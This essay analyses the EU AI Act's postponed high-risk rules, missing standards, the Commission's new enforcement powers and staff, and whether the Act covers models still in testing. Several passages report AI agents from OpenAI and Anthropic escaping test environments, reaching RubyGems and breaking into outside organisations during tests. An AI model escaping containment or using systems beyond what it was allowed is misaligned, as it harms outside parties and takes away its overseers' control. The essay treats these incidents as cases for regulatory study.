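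In July 2025 the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to pause the Act's main duties for two years. Sweden's prime minister had already called for a pause. In September Mario Draghi, whose 2024 report on European competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda, said the EU should hold back the high-risk rules until it understood their drawbacks better. In November France and Germany backed postponing those rules for a year. The U.S. government and American technology companies had also been complaining about EU digital rules.

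The Commission at first resisted a delay, and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, spoke against one, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. On November 10, Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that the draft amendments did not change the AI timetable. Nine days later the Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which included the delay.

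The official reason for the delay was that companies still lacked the tools to comply. If a company follows a "harmonised" technical standard, authorities presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) recounts that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, and that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard came out in October 2026, two months after the high-risk rules were originally due to start. It covers quality management systems, which researchers had predicted would be one of the larger costs for small firms.

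This is a good reason for some delay, but governments also contributed to the problem. Caroli points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that the standards are voluntary, because a company can show in other ways that it complies. The law does require member states to set up national authorities to enforce the rules, and many were late in doing so. Some governments were therefore asking for more time partly because of delays that governments had caused.

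Digital rights groups opposed the Omnibus. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, a coalition that included Amnesty International and Access Now argued that police forces, employers and schools were already using AI, so each month of delay left people without protection. The coalition also warned that companies would learn to treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it. Raposo also criticised the law, but she would have preferred simpler rules and thought the EU had prolonged everyone's uncertainty.

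Parliament approved the Omnibus on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

### The Commission's first cases

The Omnibus did not delay the rules for general-purpose models. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's full powers to investigate and fine them began only in August 2026. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that officials planned to rely on warnings from a panel of independent scientists in the meantime.

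One incident fell in that gap in May 2026, when OpenAI models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report the Act required.

Since August 2, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, while California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

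The Commission has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, in a report cited by Lawfare.

In late August the Commission sent questions to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into outside organisations during tests, had voluntarily handed over some documents. The Commission's AI Office found the documents insufficient and made formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

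On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or slip to January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

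Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can punish either company, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model's release. The exemption does not cover testing in "real world conditions", and the agents reached real computers. But the Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial to gather data, which does not describe an accidental escape well.

The Commission told Soares that developers must control systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. The Act gives this reading some support. It requires developers to notify the Commission once they know they are building one of the most advanced models, and early notice would be of limited use if the other duties began only at release. People familiar with the planned cases told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal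 research.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. This was a sensible design for lifts and hiring software, but an AI agent that can break out of its developer's own computers is dangerous before it reaches the market. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the rules better, but the critics' reading may be closer to the wording on testing.

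If the critics are right, the Act has a second gap like the first, because its drafters again assumed that harm would come from a product in use. Ordering a company to withdraw a model from the market would also achieve little if the model was never on sale. The American draft of June 2026 dealt with this more directly by requiring developers' safety frameworks to cover the use of models inside the company.

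### Was Europe too early?

On one reading, Europe had powers over frontier models when it needed them because it started legislating early. The original draft deserves little credit for the content of the rules on those models, which came from the amendments of 2022 and 2023. But it meant that a bill was already moving through the legislature, which governments often lack when a problem becomes urgent.

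The Act took 39 months to go from proposal to law, and the Commission got its full powers over general-purpose models two years after that. If the Commission had begun only when ChatGPT came out, and each step had taken as long, it would not have had those powers until roughly early 2028. Public alarm might have sped up the process, but legislators would also have had to start from nothing.

The other reading is that the EU imposed costs before anyone knew how to comply. That is largely true of the high-risk rules. A company that tried to be ready for August 2026 would have had no harmonised standard to follow and, in some countries, no authority to ask. It is unclear how much this hurt European AI companies, because they also have less capital and computing power than their American rivals.

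Missing standards can't fully explain the delay. The rules for general-purpose models started on time, although those models have no harmonised standards either and the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. Those rules apply to a small number of large developers, under one central regulator and with a code of practice to follow, whereas the high-risk rules depend on 27 countries and cover far more companies. Europe's mistake may have been setting a date for the high-risk rules before building the institutions to run them, rather than legislating too soon.

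Because of the postponement, companies that spent money to meet the August 2026 deadline gained little by doing so, and those that waited saved money. If most of the standards are still unfinished in late 2027, many companies will expect another delay, and some will stop preparing for the rules.
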